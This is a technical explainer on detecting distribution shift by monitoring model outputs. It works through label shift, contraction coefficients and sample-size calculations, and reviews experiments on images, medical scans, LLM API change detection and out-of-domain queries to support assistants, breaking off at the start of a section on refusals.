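At the shop, late-parcel and damaged-goods emails can both go to delivery or returns, while invoice queries go only to billing. The queue shares therefore keep the full divergence when late parcels and damaged goods grow or shrink by the same factor. This happens, for example, in a week when late parcels rise from 50% to 60%, damaged goods rise from 20% to 24%, and invoices fall from 30% to 16%. All three kinds of query to the assistant can lead to both of its outputs, so keeping the full divergence would require all three shares to change by the same factor. Since shares add up to 1, that factor could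 only be 1, and therefore any shift in the assistant's traffic loses some of its divergence in the output distribution.

The condition also helps to explain why output monitoring suits label shift so well. When only the class frequencies change, the ratio for an input is

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_y [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x)

which depends on x only through p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input in the reference period. If a model outputs exactly these probabilities, any two inputs with the same output have the same ratio, and nothing is lost. A pneumonia model with perfectly accurate probabilities would compress 50,000 pixels into one number and keep all the evidence of an outbreak. Real models only approximate these probabilities, and turning them into a yes or no loses some of the evidence. Covariate shift offers no comparable guarantee, since q(x)/p(x) can then be any function of the input,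 including one that differs between inputs to which the model responds identically.

### A ceiling without a floor

The exact formula requires knowledge of the shift. An operator who knows only K can still calculate the largest fraction of any shift that could reach the outputs. For total variation, this fraction is the *contraction coefficient*:

α(K) = the largest total variation between K(ŷ|x₁) and K(ŷ|x₂) over all pairs of inputs x₁, x₂

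The assistant answers routine queries with probability 0.9 and complex queries with probability 0.3. This is the largest difference between any two query types, so the assistant's coefficient is 0.6. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) calls this quantity Dobrushin's coefficient, and older work calls it the coefficient of ergodicity.

It sets a limit because any shift amounts to moving pieces of traffic from one kind of input to another. Moving 1% of the traffic from x₁ to x₂ changes the output distribution by 1% times the total variation between the two responses, which is at most α(K) times 1%. The pieces together add up to the total variation between the input distributions, and their effects can reinforce or offset each other but cannot exceed their sum. So

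TV(q(ŷ), p(ŷ)) ≤ α(K) TV(q(x), p(x))

For the assistant's input shift of 0.48, the output distribution could change by at most 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288, but the actual change is zero. The output change is 0.6 of the input shift when routine queries replace complex ones, 0.3 when out-of-domain queries replace only routine or only complex ones, and zero when out-of-domain queries replace both in equal numbers. The coefficient is the largest of these fractions, but the shift that actually happens can be any of these kinds.

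Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) show in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that α(K) is also an upper limit on the fraction of every other f-divergence that survives, and that no smaller limit holds for total variation. Their mapping represents errors in training data, but the mathematics is the same. A guaranteed minimum would have to come from the smallest fraction of any shift that survives, which is zero whenever K has an invisible direction. Even when the coefficient is 1, the output can lose part of a shift. The shop's router has a coefficient of 1 because invoice queries and late-parcel emails never share a queue, yet it removes 39% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in December.

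For other divergences the true ceiling is often lower than α(K). The MIT notes give the example of a channel that flips a binary signal with probability δ. Such a channel passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so with δ = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.64, while α(K) is 0.8. The ceiling can also depend on the reference traffic. Sason (2019), in *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications*, collects results of this kind, and they imply that, for small shifts, the largest surviving fraction is the square of a correlation between input and output. When there are only two outputs, this is the share of the output's variance that the kind of input explains. For the assistant's reference traffic it is

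(0.49 × 0.3² + 0.49 × 0.3²) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.37

Even a small swap of complex for routine queries, the most visible shift possible, loses about 63% of its divergence in nats.

When one mapping follows another, the coefficient of the combined mapping is at most the product of their coefficients. Suppose the company can't log escalations directly, so it uses a second model to label each reply as an answer or an escalation, and that model mislabels 10% of each. The labelling has a coefficient of 0.8, so the ceiling for the whole process falls from 0.6 to 0.48.

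### From lost divergence to sample size

Exact cancellation is a special case, but the output distribution can also lose most of an input shift when the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose the assistant answers 65% of out-of-domain queries instead of 60%. As these queries grow from 2% to 50% of all queries, the overall answer rate rises from 0.601 to 0.625. The output divergence is about 0.0012 nats, roughly a thousandth of the input divergence.

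A standard approximation for comparing two rates, a and b, gives the number of cases needed in each window:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so the test raises an alarm in 5% of comparisons when there is no shift. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real shift. With rates of 0.601 and 0.625, n is about 6,500. If the operator counts the out-of-domain queries instead, the rates are 0.02 and 0.50 and n is about 10. The approximation is crude for such small numbers, and Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use it, gives about 14. With either figure, monitoring the outputs requires several hundred times as much data.

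The required number depends mostly on how close the out-of-domain answer probability is to 0.6:

| Out-of-domain answer probability | Reference answer rate | Current answer rate | Queries needed per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | no number is enough |
| 0.61 | 0.600 | 0.605 | about 163,000 |
| 0.65 | 0.601 | 0.625 | about 6,500 |
| 0.70 | 0.602 | 0.650 | about 1,600 |
| 0.90 | 0.606 | 0.750 | about 160 |

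Halving the distance to 0.6 roughly quadruples the number of queries. A long, stable reference history helps somewhat, because if the company knows the old rate of 0.601 precisely, the current window needs only about 3,200 queries.

From the contraction coefficient, one would have expected a much smaller difference. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that when a standard argument gives a minimum of n clean observations for a task, the same argument gives a minimum of n/α(K) observations that have passed through the mapping. With α(K) near 0.6, that is about 1.7 times as many. This minimum is correct, but it is a poor guide to how many observations are needed when a shift is close to an invisible direction.

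To count out-of-domain queries, an operator needs a classifier or a person to recognize them. The classifier can be imperfect. If it mislabels 10% of in-domain queries and 10% of out-of-domain queries, the measured out-of-domain share still rises from 11.6% to 50%, and about 19 queries per window are enough to detect the shift. The classifier is also a mapping, with a contraction coefficient of 0.8, but it preserves the distinction between in-domain and out-of-domain queries, whose proportions have changed. A classifier that had never seen requests for legal advice might do much worse.

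Besides sampling noise, ordinary variation in traffic can hide an input shift. At 500 queries a day, the assistant takes 13 days to collect 6,500, and the ordinary traffic varies during that time. If routine queries gain four percentage points at the expense of complex ones, the answer rate rises by 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024, the same change as when out-of-domain queries grow from 2% to half of the traffic. An operator who regards a four-point swing between routine and complex queries as normal has to tolerate changes of that size in the answer rate, and so will not notice the out-of-domain shift at any sample size. The calculation above also treats queries as independent, but real queries often arrive in clusters, for example after an outage, which makes the rates even noisier.

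### What fixed-probe tests measure

The chain rule also shows why a fixed-probe test cannot make up for this loss. The prompts have the same frequencies π(x) both times, so the input term of the chain rule is D(π‖π) = 0. If K is the old response mapping and K′ the new one, only the conditional term is left:

Σₓ π(x) D(K′(ŷ|x)‖K(ŷ|x))

While the model is frozen, K′ equals K, so the fixed-probe result is also zero. The formula does not include the user distributions p(x) and q(x), so a shift in users' inputs cannot change the result, apart from sampling noise in the replies. In the original example, where the assistant answers 60% of out-of-domain queries, a fixed-probe test and an output monitor both give zero even though the input distribution has shifted by 1.27 nats.

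People build these tests to detect changes in K, so this is not a defect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the same prompt distribution, π(x), on both sides of its hypotheses. It compares π(x)P(y|x) with π(x)Q(y|x), where P is a trusted model, Q is the service under test, and y is the model's reply. The test collects several replies to each prompt from both sources and counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If replies from the same source match each other more than they match replies from the other source, the two distributions differ.

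In simulations with 25 prompts asking the model to continue short Wikipedia passages, the test reached a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten replies per prompt. The changes tested included hidden watermarks and *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 produced a different distribution from the weights Meta had released.

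*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by using "border inputs" as probes. These are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At temperature zero a model normally picks the top token every time, but on a border input it alternates between the tied ones. A tiny change to the model's parameters can break the tie, after which only one token appears. To find border inputs, the method submits random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference and later compares them with three new replies to each.

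Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services this way and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirms one of them, a switch from a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two more may relate to another entry in the same changelog, and the remaining five are unexplained.

With so few replies, sampling noise can be considerable. Three draws from an evenly tied pair of tokens all match a quarter of the time, which on a single prompt would look like a broken tie. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over prompts and count a change only if it lasts at least four days. They also cite work that traces variation between identical runs to the batch sizes a server uses under different loads, so a surge in users could alter K itself very slightly. A sensitive enough probe might detect that change, but the change would come from the number of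 requests, not their content.

The same statistical test on outputs can support different conclusions, depending on whether the prompts are fixed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) prompt language models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, compute features such as sentiment and the variety of words, and compare the features of two collections with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. An output monitor could apply the same tests to replies from live traffic, but a difference could then come from the model or from the users, whereas with fixed prompts it points to the model.

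A fixed-probe test that pools the replies from all its prompts can also miss changes in the model, because changes on different prompts can cancel, just as changes in traffic can. By the chain rule, the divergence between the pooled replies is at most the average of the per-prompt divergences. Gao and colleagues avoid this cancellation by comparing only replies to the same prompt.

A change can also be confined to prompts that the tester did not include. A provider that adds a filter for one topic, such as medical questions, might leave all other replies unchanged, and probes without medical questions would then miss it. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that this is less of a problem for retraining. They trained a Llama model further on computer code, and their test detected the difference from its continuations of Wikipedia passages with more than 50% power after a single pass through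 the training data.

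## Which input shifts output monitors do detect

Label shift is an exception to the cancellations described so far, because a reasonably good classifier's predictions change with the class frequencies. Lipton and colleagues proved this and called the resulting test *black box shift detection*, because it uses only the model's outputs. In later experiments, such tests also detected many shifts that the proof does not cover, but missed some others almost completely.

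### The guarantee under label shift

The theorem has three conditions. The shift must be a label shift, so that q(x|y) = p(x|y). Every class in the current traffic must have occurred in the reference period. The confusion matrix C must be invertible. When all three hold, the frequencies of the predicted labels change if and only if the frequencies of the true classes change.

The proof begins with the confusion matrix in the current period. The model has access only to the input, so its chance of predicting ŷ for a member of class y is an average over the inputs in that class:

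C_q(ŷ|y) = Σₓ K(ŷ|x) q(x|y)

K is frozen, and under label shift q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so this sum is the same as in the reference period and the confusion matrix has not changed. By the earlier formula, the prediction frequencies then change by Σ_y C(ŷ|y) [q(y) − p(y)]. An invertible matrix never maps a nonzero vector to zero, so the prediction frequencies change exactly when the class frequencies do.

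Suppose a pneumonia model flags 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. When 1% of patients are ill, it flags 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.85% of everyone. When 10% are ill, it flags 13.5%. The hospital can also calculate the share of ill patients from the flag rate, as (flag rate − 0.05) / 0.85. For a flag rate of 13.5%, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10%.

The guarantee also holds for a bad model. A model that flags 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones is close to useless for diagnosis, but its flag rate still rises in the outbreak, from 20.1% to 21.0%. However, by the formula for comparing two rates, detecting the outbreak takes about 230 patients per window with the good model and about 32,000 with the bad one. Similarly, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues derive for the estimated class frequencies grows without limit as the confusion matrix gets closer to being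 non-invertible.

The guarantee fails when a new class appears, such as a new lung disease, because C then has more columns than rows and can't be invertible. If the good model flags 47.5% of the new patients, halfway between its other two rates, they can leave the output distribution unchanged, just as the support assistant's out-of-domain queries did.

Lipton and colleagues add that C is typically invertible, because a classifier usually predicts a class more often for its true members than for members of any other class. For two or three classes this condition is enough. For four it isn't always, as this confusion matrix shows:

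| Prediction | True class A | True class B | True class C | True class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The largest number in every row is on the diagonal, as the condition requires. But columns A and B add up to the same numbers as columns C and D, so one case each of C and D can replace one case each of A and B without changing the distribution of predictions. A safer condition is that the model classifies more than half of every class correctly, which always makes the matrix invertible. An operator with labelled reference data can also compute the matrix and check whether it is invertible.

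Hard labels sometimes fail this check because a rare class may never be the model's most likely answer, in which case the model never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead. If a model assigns a rare disease an average probability of 8% for patients who have it and 1% for everyone else, the average across all patients rises in an outbreak, even though the model never predicts the disease.

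### Where the proof fails under covariate shift

Covariate shift keeps p(y|x) fixed but can change p(x|y). The sum for C_q(ŷ|y) can then weight the inputs within each class differently, so the confusion matrix can change along with the class frequencies. The rest of the proof assumes that C is constant, so it does not apply when C changes.

Take a pneumonia model that flags every X-ray with a dense shadow, half of those with a faint shadow, and none of the clear ones:

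| Kind of X-ray | Truly ill | Flagged | Reference share | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% | 80% | 75% |
| Faint shadow | 80% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Dense shadow | 80% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The chance of illness for each kind of X-ray stays the same, so this is a covariate shift. The share of ill patients rises from 16% to 20%, but the flag rate is 15% in both periods. The confusion matrix has changed, because more of the ill patients now have faint shadows and the model flags only 60% of ill patients, down from 75%. A hospital that assumed label shift would conclude from the steady flag rate that the share of ill patients had not changed.

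Lipton and colleagues therefore claim no such equivalence for shifts in general, but their test can sometimes detect covariate shift anyway, which they describe as a surprising byproduct. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does so.

### Simulated shifts in small images

In the standard early comparison, Rabanser and colleagues altered test images in various ways from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They drew between 10 and 10,000 altered images and tested whether these differed from unaltered ones at a significance level of 5%. They ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every pixel value of the raw images and on each of the classifier's *softmax outputs*, the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. For the classifier's hard labels, they used a chi-squared test, which compares two tables of counts. They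 also tested 32 numbers computed by an untrained autoencoder, a network that compresses each image.

| What the test compares | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Hard labels | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Raw pixels | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The table shows detection rates averaged over all the simulated shifts. The softmax outputs had the highest rate at every sample size shown, with the largest advantage in small samples. At 10,000 images, the compressed inputs did almost as well. Hard labels did worst because a classifier usually still labels a slightly rotated photograph of a dog "dog", only with less confidence.

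Detection rates varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With softmax outputs and 10,000 images, the tests always detected medium image changes, which combined rotation, displacement and zoom. They detected adversarial changes, tiny alterations computed to fool a classifier, 90% of the time. They always detected large random noise, but detected medium noise only 37% of the time and small noise 10%. Each of these rates seems to come from 30 runs (two datasets, three proportions of altered images and five random splits), so 10% would be three detections, and false alarms alone could produce one or two.

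The theorem guarantees that a pure label shift changes the output frequencies, but not that any particular sample is large enough to show the change. When Rabanser and colleagues created such a shift by removing some of the images of one class, it was one of the harder shifts to detect. The softmax test detected it in 70% of runs with 10,000 images and 40% with 1,000, probably because the change was small. Removing a tenth of the images from one of ten equally sized classes lowers that class's share from 10% to 9.1%. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that drop would take about 16,000 images per window, even if all the true labels were known.

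The softmax test detected shifts more often when they affected a larger share of the images. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of shifts that altered every image and 54% of those that altered one in ten.

### Why an output test can beat an input test

A test on ten output probabilities can outperform a test on all the pixels, even though the outputs cannot shift more than the inputs under the data processing inequality. The inequality applies to the full distributions, while a test with limited data uses only part of the difference between them. The part that changed is harder to find when there are more dimensions.

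An idealized case makes the trade visible. Suppose an input consists of 784 independent measurements, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1. After a shift, the mean of every measurement is 0.05 higher. Three tests, all at 5% significance and 80% power, need very different amounts of data:

- Separate tests on each measurement need about 1,000 inputs per window. With 784 tests, each must use a much stricter significance level, 0.05/784, to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%. (This is the *Bonferroni correction*, which Rabanser and colleagues also used.)
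- A test that adds up the squared differences in all 784 means needs about 100.
- A test on the output of a model that simply adds the measurements needs about eight. The small changes all point the same way, so the total moves by 1.4 of its standard deviations.

If half of the measurements rise by 0.05 and the other half fall by 0.05, the total has exactly the same distribution as before, so the output test cannot detect the shift. The other two tests need as much data as they did in the original case. Reducing the input to one number therefore greatly reduces the data needed to detect a shift, but only if the shift changes that number's distribution.

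Output tests do well under label shift because a trained classifier combines pixels in ways that separate the classes, and the distribution of those combinations changes when the class frequencies do. Lipton and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing some of the fives. When half were removed, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the outputs of a small network had more power than a leading test on the images, and came close to a test on the true labels, which no operator would have. Its power also grew as they trained the network longer.

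Detection also depends on the statistical test. With 1,000 images, Rabanser and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.70 when they tested each class probability separately and 0.50 when they compared all ten probabilities jointly with a *kernel test*, which measures how similar the points in two samples are to one another.

On larger images, the advantage of testing outputs depends on the window size, which is the number of images tested together. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They altered images with noise, rotation, zoom and adversarial changes, and substituted two sets of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a shifted window a higher score than an unshifted one, so 50%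 is chance. On ResNet50, a widely used network, tests on the softmax outputs reached 61% with ten images, against 72% for tests on the *embedding*, the network's internal description of the image just before the output. With 20 or more images, tests on the softmax outputs did better, reaching 100% against 86% at 1,000 images.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues got better results in small windows by discarding even more information. Their detector keeps only the model's confidence on each image and raises an alarm when too few images exceed thresholds set on the reference data. With 50 images, it scored above 90% on all three networks they tried, while the softmax tests reached 87% on ResNet50. The method suits the shifts they chose because damaged and confusing images tend to lower a model's confidence. But it detects only drops in confidence, so it would miss a shift that left confidence unchanged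 or raised it.

### Prevalence, patients and scanners

Medical images allow a more realistic comparison, because the records often include who the patient was and which machine took the picture. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by resampling real images to include, for example, more patients who were ill, fewer women or more scans from one machine. On each shifted sample they ran softmax tests on a diagnostic model's outputs and kernel tests on image features from various encoders. They repeated every comparison 200 times.

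The two kinds of test detected different shifts. For *prevalence shift*, a change in how common the disease is, the output tests were clearly the best. Even with 1,000 images, the feature tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. (The paper's definition of prevalence shift mistakenly keeps p(y|x) fixed, but resampling by diagnosis keeps p(x|y) fixed, as it should.)

When the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients changed, the output tests detected the shift less than 5% of the time, which is no better than the false-alarm rate of a test at the 5% level. Tests on features from encoders trained without labels detected, on average, 85% of the same shifts with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. With 250 mammogram examinations, the output tests detected 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%.

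The X-ray model presumably makes little use of a patient's sex when estimating the probability of pneumonia, which would make this a case of the ignored feature. The model seems to start losing information about sex before the final output, because features taken from inside it were also worse for detecting the sex shifts than features from the encoders trained without labels. Those encoders have no particular task, so they are less likely to discard information.

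Roschewitz and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, by Koch and colleagues, with nearly the opposite result. For models that grade diabetic eye disease, output tests detected the shifts studied, and kernel tests on features were less accurate. Both results could hold if the shifts in the earlier work affected the grades more, or if the features it used were less sensitive to them. Neither kind of test is better in general, and Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both, with a correction for the extra tests. With 1,000 images, their combined detector caught nearly every shift they tried more than 80% of the time.

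Running both also helps to explain an alarm. If a model's flag rate doubles, the cause may be an outbreak or a new scanner whose images look like pneumonia, and the outputs alone may not distinguish the two. Lipton and colleagues suggest estimating the new class frequencies from the outputs, reweighting the reference data to match, and testing whether the reweighted inputs agree with the new ones. If they do, label shift is a reasonable explanation. Roschewitz and colleagues built a similar procedure, which correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000.

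### Streams of language-model decisions

Many language models now choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should get a message. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared monitors for this kind of use in the preprint *SHIFT-JEV*. They fine-tuned two small models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose from numbered options and return a probability for each. The normal traffic was a mix of news topics, film-review sentiment, yes/no questions and school science. Each simulated stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 that were partly or entirely shifted. They used 50 streams for each combination of source and proportion of shifted items.

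The experiments covered four kinds of shift. In *domain shift*, the items came from a new task (banking requests, financial tweets or exam questions). With *emerging classes*, half of the new requests matched none of the offered topics. *Class-prior shift* made some news topics 10 or 100 times as common as others. *Candidate changes* reordered, reworded or added options, or removed the correct one.

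Most of the monitors used CUSUM, a running total of deviations from normal that triggers an alarm when it passes a limit. One tracked the inputs through each text's distance from its nearest neighbours in the reference data. Others tracked the model's highest probability, its entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability over the options) or a learned estimate of the risk of error. The label monitor used a chi-squared test on the chosen options in a window of 50 decisions. The table gives the percentage of fully shifted streams that each monitor detected, with the smaller model first:

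| Monitor | Domain shift | Emerging classes | Class-prior shift | Candidate changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Highest probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| Entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Estimated risk | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Predicted labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

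Only the label monitor, which tracks the model's outputs, detected class-prior shift, after about 36 items on average. With half of the new items shifted, it still found 80% and 86%. The input monitor missed this shift, although the input distribution had changed, because it measures how unusual each text is. A stream with many more sports stories contains no unusual texts.

The label monitor's success under domain shift is harder to interpret because the new tasks also came with new lists of options, 77 for the banking requests and 20 for the tweets. If the monitor counts option numbers, a choice of option 50 proves a change whatever the text is about. The monitor must also have detected most streams of exam questions, which have only four options each. If the rates average the three tasks equally, it detected at least about 90% of these streams with the smaller model and 80% with the larger.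 But the normal traffic includes tasks with only two options, so four-option questions would make options three and four more common even if the model chose at random. The experiment therefore can't show how well monitoring predicted labels detects a new domain when the list of options stays the same, as when a shop always sorts emails into the same three queues.

Entropy did far worse than the highest probability, though both measure the model's confidence. Saeed and colleagues describe an entropy normalized for the number of options, which may have removed part of the change that came with longer lists. All the alarm limits were set for at most 5% false alarms in simulation, but on fresh streams without a shift, the label monitor's false alarm rate was 6% with the smaller model and 10% with the larger.

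### What each kind of output reveals

Hard labels are good evidence about class frequencies. They also change when a shift moves many inputs across a decision boundary, but not when the shift is smaller, which is why they did worst in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues. Confidence drops when inputs become noisy or unfamiliar, but it doesn't indicate which class the model chose, so a stream of easy sports stories looks the same as a stream of easy business stories.

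The full probability vector contains both, so it is usually better to store when the model provides it. It still cannot show a change that the model hardly responds to. Tests on full softmax outputs barely detected the small noise in the digits or the change in the proportion of women among the X-ray patients.

None of these experiments covers a chatbot whose operator monitors summaries of free text, but the theorem can also apply with topics in place of classes. If users ask about the same topics in the same way and only the mix changes, the summary changes with the mix, provided that the matrix of summary values by topic has linearly independent columns. A classifier usually meets this condition easily because it has as many outputs as classes, but a single refusal flag cannot meet it for a chatbot with ten topics. A summary that records the topic of each reply works much more like a hard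 label, and would have detected the travel chatbot's new tax questions if it had a category for them.

### Simulated and real shifts

The 0.79 detection rate that Rabanser and colleagues report is an average over the shifts they chose, not the probability that an output monitor will detect the next real shift. With the same test and sample size, the average would have been 0.40 if they had included only small noise and removed classes, and 1 if they had included only medium and large image changes.

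Their choice of shifts probably favours output monitors, as does that of Bar-Shalom and colleagues. Noise, rotation and adversarial changes mostly make an image harder to classify, which changes the model's probabilities. A change in who the patients are can leave every image as clear as before. When Roschewitz and colleagues tested such changes with real patients and machines, the output tests did much worse. These shifts were still partly artificial, because the experimenters changed the mix abruptly and mostly one attribute at a time. A hospital that opens a new clinic may get new machines, new patients and a different rate of disease all at once. The combined shift could be easier to detect, or some of the effects could cancel out.

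A few shifts in these experiments were unintended. Rabanser and colleagues tested the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be random samples from the same source, and found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They confirmed this with a direct test on the pixels. The difference is barely visible to a person and did not harm the classifier.

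These image tests also treat inputs as independent draws, and Rabanser and colleagues leave streams of related inputs to future work. Live traffic contains clusters of related inputs, which cause more false alarms. An operator who wants few false alarms has to raise the threshold, and will then detect fewer real shifts than the published rates suggest.

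## Why out-of-domain use can leave the outputs looking normal

Detection rates show how often a monitor catches a shift, but an operator mostly wants to know whether the model's answers have become worse. The usual measure is the average loss over all traffic:

R(p) = Σₓ p(x) ℓ(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the model's average loss on input x, for example the probability that it answers x wrongly. As long as the model and the true answers stay the same, so does ℓ(x), and a shift changes the average loss by

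R(q) − R(p) = Σₓ ℓ(x) [q(x) − p(x)]

A change in the output marginal follows the same formula, with K(ŷ|x) in place of ℓ(x). The changes in traffic can therefore cancel in one sum but not in the other.

### The support assistant's error rate

Suppose the support assistant gives a wrong answer to 3% of routine queries, 10% of complex ones and 40% of out-of-domain ones. An escalated query never counts as an error. As out-of-domain queries grow from 2% to 50% of the traffic, the overall error rate changes as follows:

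| Kind of query | Answered wrongly | Contribution, reference | Contribution, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3% | 0.49 × 3% = 1.47% | 0.25 × 3% = 0.75% |
| Complex | 10% | 0.49 × 10% = 4.90% | 0.25 × 10% = 2.50% |
| Out-of-domain | 40% | 0.02 × 40% = 0.80% | 0.50 × 40% = 20.00% |
| All queries | | 7.17% | 23.25% |

The error rate more than triples, from about 7 wrong answers in every 60 during the reference period to about 23 now, but the assistant still answers 60% of all queries.

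The answer rate could also have stayed steady if the shift had been harmless. If the assistant answered only 6.5% of out-of-domain queries wrongly, halfway between the other two rates, the overall error rate would be 6.5% in both periods. With the same answer rate, the current error rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if all the out-of-domain answers were correct, to about 33%, if all of them were wrong.

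In the example, about 3% of the assistant's answers to routine queries are wrong, compared with a third of those to complex queries and two thirds of those to out-of-domain queries. The error rate therefore depends on the mix of queries as well as the answer rate. If 12% of answers were wrong for every kind of query, the error rate would be 12% of the answer rate whatever the mix.

Models that report a confidence with each answer provide more information for monitoring. If 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level and for every kind of input, then the average confidence equals the accuracy. This works under out-of-domain use only if the confidence drops on inputs that the model handles badly.

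### Familiar outputs for unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, so every input ends up in one of them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a cat and dog classifier that receives a picture of a fox and can only output "cat" or "dog". Likewise, if people start sending job applications to the shop, the router still puts each one in delivery, billing or returns, so each output looks ordinary on its own.

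The classifier's confidence may not reveal the problem either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so along a straight line away from the training data, its class scores eventually change at a constant rate, and the gap between the two highest scores usually keeps growing with distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. About five times farther out, the gap is roughly 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%.

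This result concerns inputs with extreme values, which some kinds of input, such as images with bounded pixels, can't have. The proof also doesn't cover the transformers behind today's chatbots. Confidence often drops on unfamiliar inputs, as it did on the emerging classes that Saeed and colleagues tested, but an operator can't count on this without testing the model on inputs of that kind.

A language model is not limited to a list of classes, so it can reply that a question is outside its competence. Whether it does so depends on its training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning can discourage such replies. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being correct averages 0.05, while admitting ignorance always gets 0. The model therefore learns to guess, in the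 same format it uses when it knows the answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers related evidence about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It finds that the models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often fail to abstain when it isn't.

A model's reasoning can also look normal when its answer is wrong. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles. One operation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ, and another moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the steps.

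Zhao and colleagues tested models on combinations of operations. When the models had seen a combination in training, their steps and answers matched the correct ones 100% of the time. On a new combination of familiar operations, they matched only 0.01% of the time. In one such test, the written reasoning was still always correct and only the final answers were wrong. When models trained on four-letter strings were given shorter or longer ones, they added or removed letters to keep their reasoning at the length they had learned. A monitor of reply length would detect little in that case.

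Fine-tuned versions of two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, showed similar declines. But the puzzles are far simpler than real requests, and the evidence on length comes from individual examples, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

More realistic evidence comes from models that receive no image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, and left out the pictures. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that are common in evaluations raised the rate for most models to between 90% and 100%.

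If an app's image upload breaks, its users may continue to get fluent, detailed descriptions. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of missing images and descriptions of real ones. A monitor of length, tone or refusals could easily miss the fault, but one that recorded diagnoses might do better. When asked 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro mostly diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas. If the upload broke at a clinic whose patients are mostly healthy, the share of alarming diagnoses would probably rise.

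### Refusals and other visible signs

The most obvious sign of out-of-domain use is a jump in refusals. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models refuse out-of-domain requests. They instructed each model to act as one of 21 assistants with a narrow purpose, such as scheduling medical appointments, and to refuse everything else. They then asked it questions that fit the purpose and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects.

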